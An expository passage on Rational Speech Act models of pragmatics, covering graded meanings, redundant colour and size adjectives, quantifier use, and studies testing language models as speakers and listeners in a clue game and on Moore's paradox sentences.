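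A plain SoftMax speaker will sometimes add a redundant word by chance. If meanings are strict and "small" already identifies a pin, "small blue" is exactly as informative and differs only in cost. The same holds for a redundant size word, so the model predicts that speakers add redundant color and size words equally often. *When redundancy is useful* removes this symmetry by using graded meanings.

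An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A size word has the value 0.8 for an object it fits and 0.2 for one it doesn't, because people can disagree about what counts as small. Colour words are clearer, so their values are 0.99 and 0.01. The speaker wants the small blue pin.

| Other pins | Short description | L0 finds the right pin | With the extra adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A big blue one and a big red one | "small" | 67% | 80% |
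| A small red one and a big red one | "blue" | 98.0% | 98.8% |

The extra colour word now helps a listener who is unsure what the speaker counts as small, while the extra size word helps very little. If an additional adjective lowers the utility by 0.05, an exact maximiser who chooses between the short and the long description will always add the colour and never add the size. A SoftMax speaker with α = 10 will add the colour 79% of the time and the size 40%. The utility explains why people mention colour more often, and the choice rule explains why their choices vary. The same idea applies to unusual objects. The word "banana" fits a blue banana poorly, so mentioning its colour is useful even when only one banana is in sight.

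The drawback of graded meanings is that they add parameters that can produce the same effects as α. A low rate of redundancy may mean that the words are clear, that adjectives are costly, or that the speaker is not very sensitive to small gains.

The gradual pattern in how people use quantifiers might come from the meanings of the words or from the speaker's reasoning about the listener. People readily say "some" when a few of the dots in a picture are red, but less and less readily as the number grows. One explanation is that "some" has a prototype and fits large proportions badly. Van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland (2021) compared this view with strict truth conditions by combining each with a model of a speaker who reasons about the listener, and testing both against data from a large production study. The strict meanings explained people's choices just as well as the prototypes did.

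A small example makes the result less surprising. Suppose there are ten dots, any number of which are equally likely to be red, and "some" means at least one, "most" at least six and "all" ten. At α = 1, the SoftMax speaker always says "some" for one to five red dots, 33% of the time for six to nine and 8% of the time for ten. Errors in judging the number would turn these steps into a gradual decline. A speaker who always maximised utility would stop using "some" at six, so a gradual decline would have to come from perception or from differences between people.

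This supports the choice rule only indirectly. A speaker with prototypes and a different α can produce nearly the same curve, so production frequencies alone don't show whether the gradience comes from the meanings or from the choices.

### Language models as speakers and listeners

Some recent studies have put language models in the roles of speaker and listener. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) uses a party game in which a speaker gives a clue for a point on a scale, such as 70 out of 100 between "hot" and "cold", and the listener guesses the number. The best human clue for that point was "early winter", for which people guessed 76 on average. The study collected clues and guesses from 708 people for 100 such problems, and tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks.

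The researchers built an RSA speaker on top of each language model. The model's own guesses served as L0, the model proposed alternative clues, and the speaker rule with α = 1 chose among them. This gave significantly better clues than asking the model for one directly, and better ones than letting it reason step by step first. The best models' guesses were already close to human accuracy, and adding an RSA listener did not significantly improve the models' guesses, possibly because the models were overconfident listeners whose guesses were concentrated on fewer answers than people's were.

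In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way a language model interprets sentences follows from the way it chooses them. They tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but nobody can sensibly assert. The models judged such sentences odd, and accepted them more readily when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud. Zheng and colleagues then asked each model which sentences it could say in a given situation, and separately which situations a speaker of each sentence could be in.

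In an RSA model, L1 assigns probability only to situations in which S1 would use the message. The language models did not follow this rule. When the evidence showed that something was true but the speaker believed it was false, the models acting as speakers would only deny it. As listeners, they treated it as possible that someone in that position would say the paradoxical sentence. Letting the models reason before answering made such mismatches more frequent, and their written reasoning mostly applied a remembered rule about the paradox.
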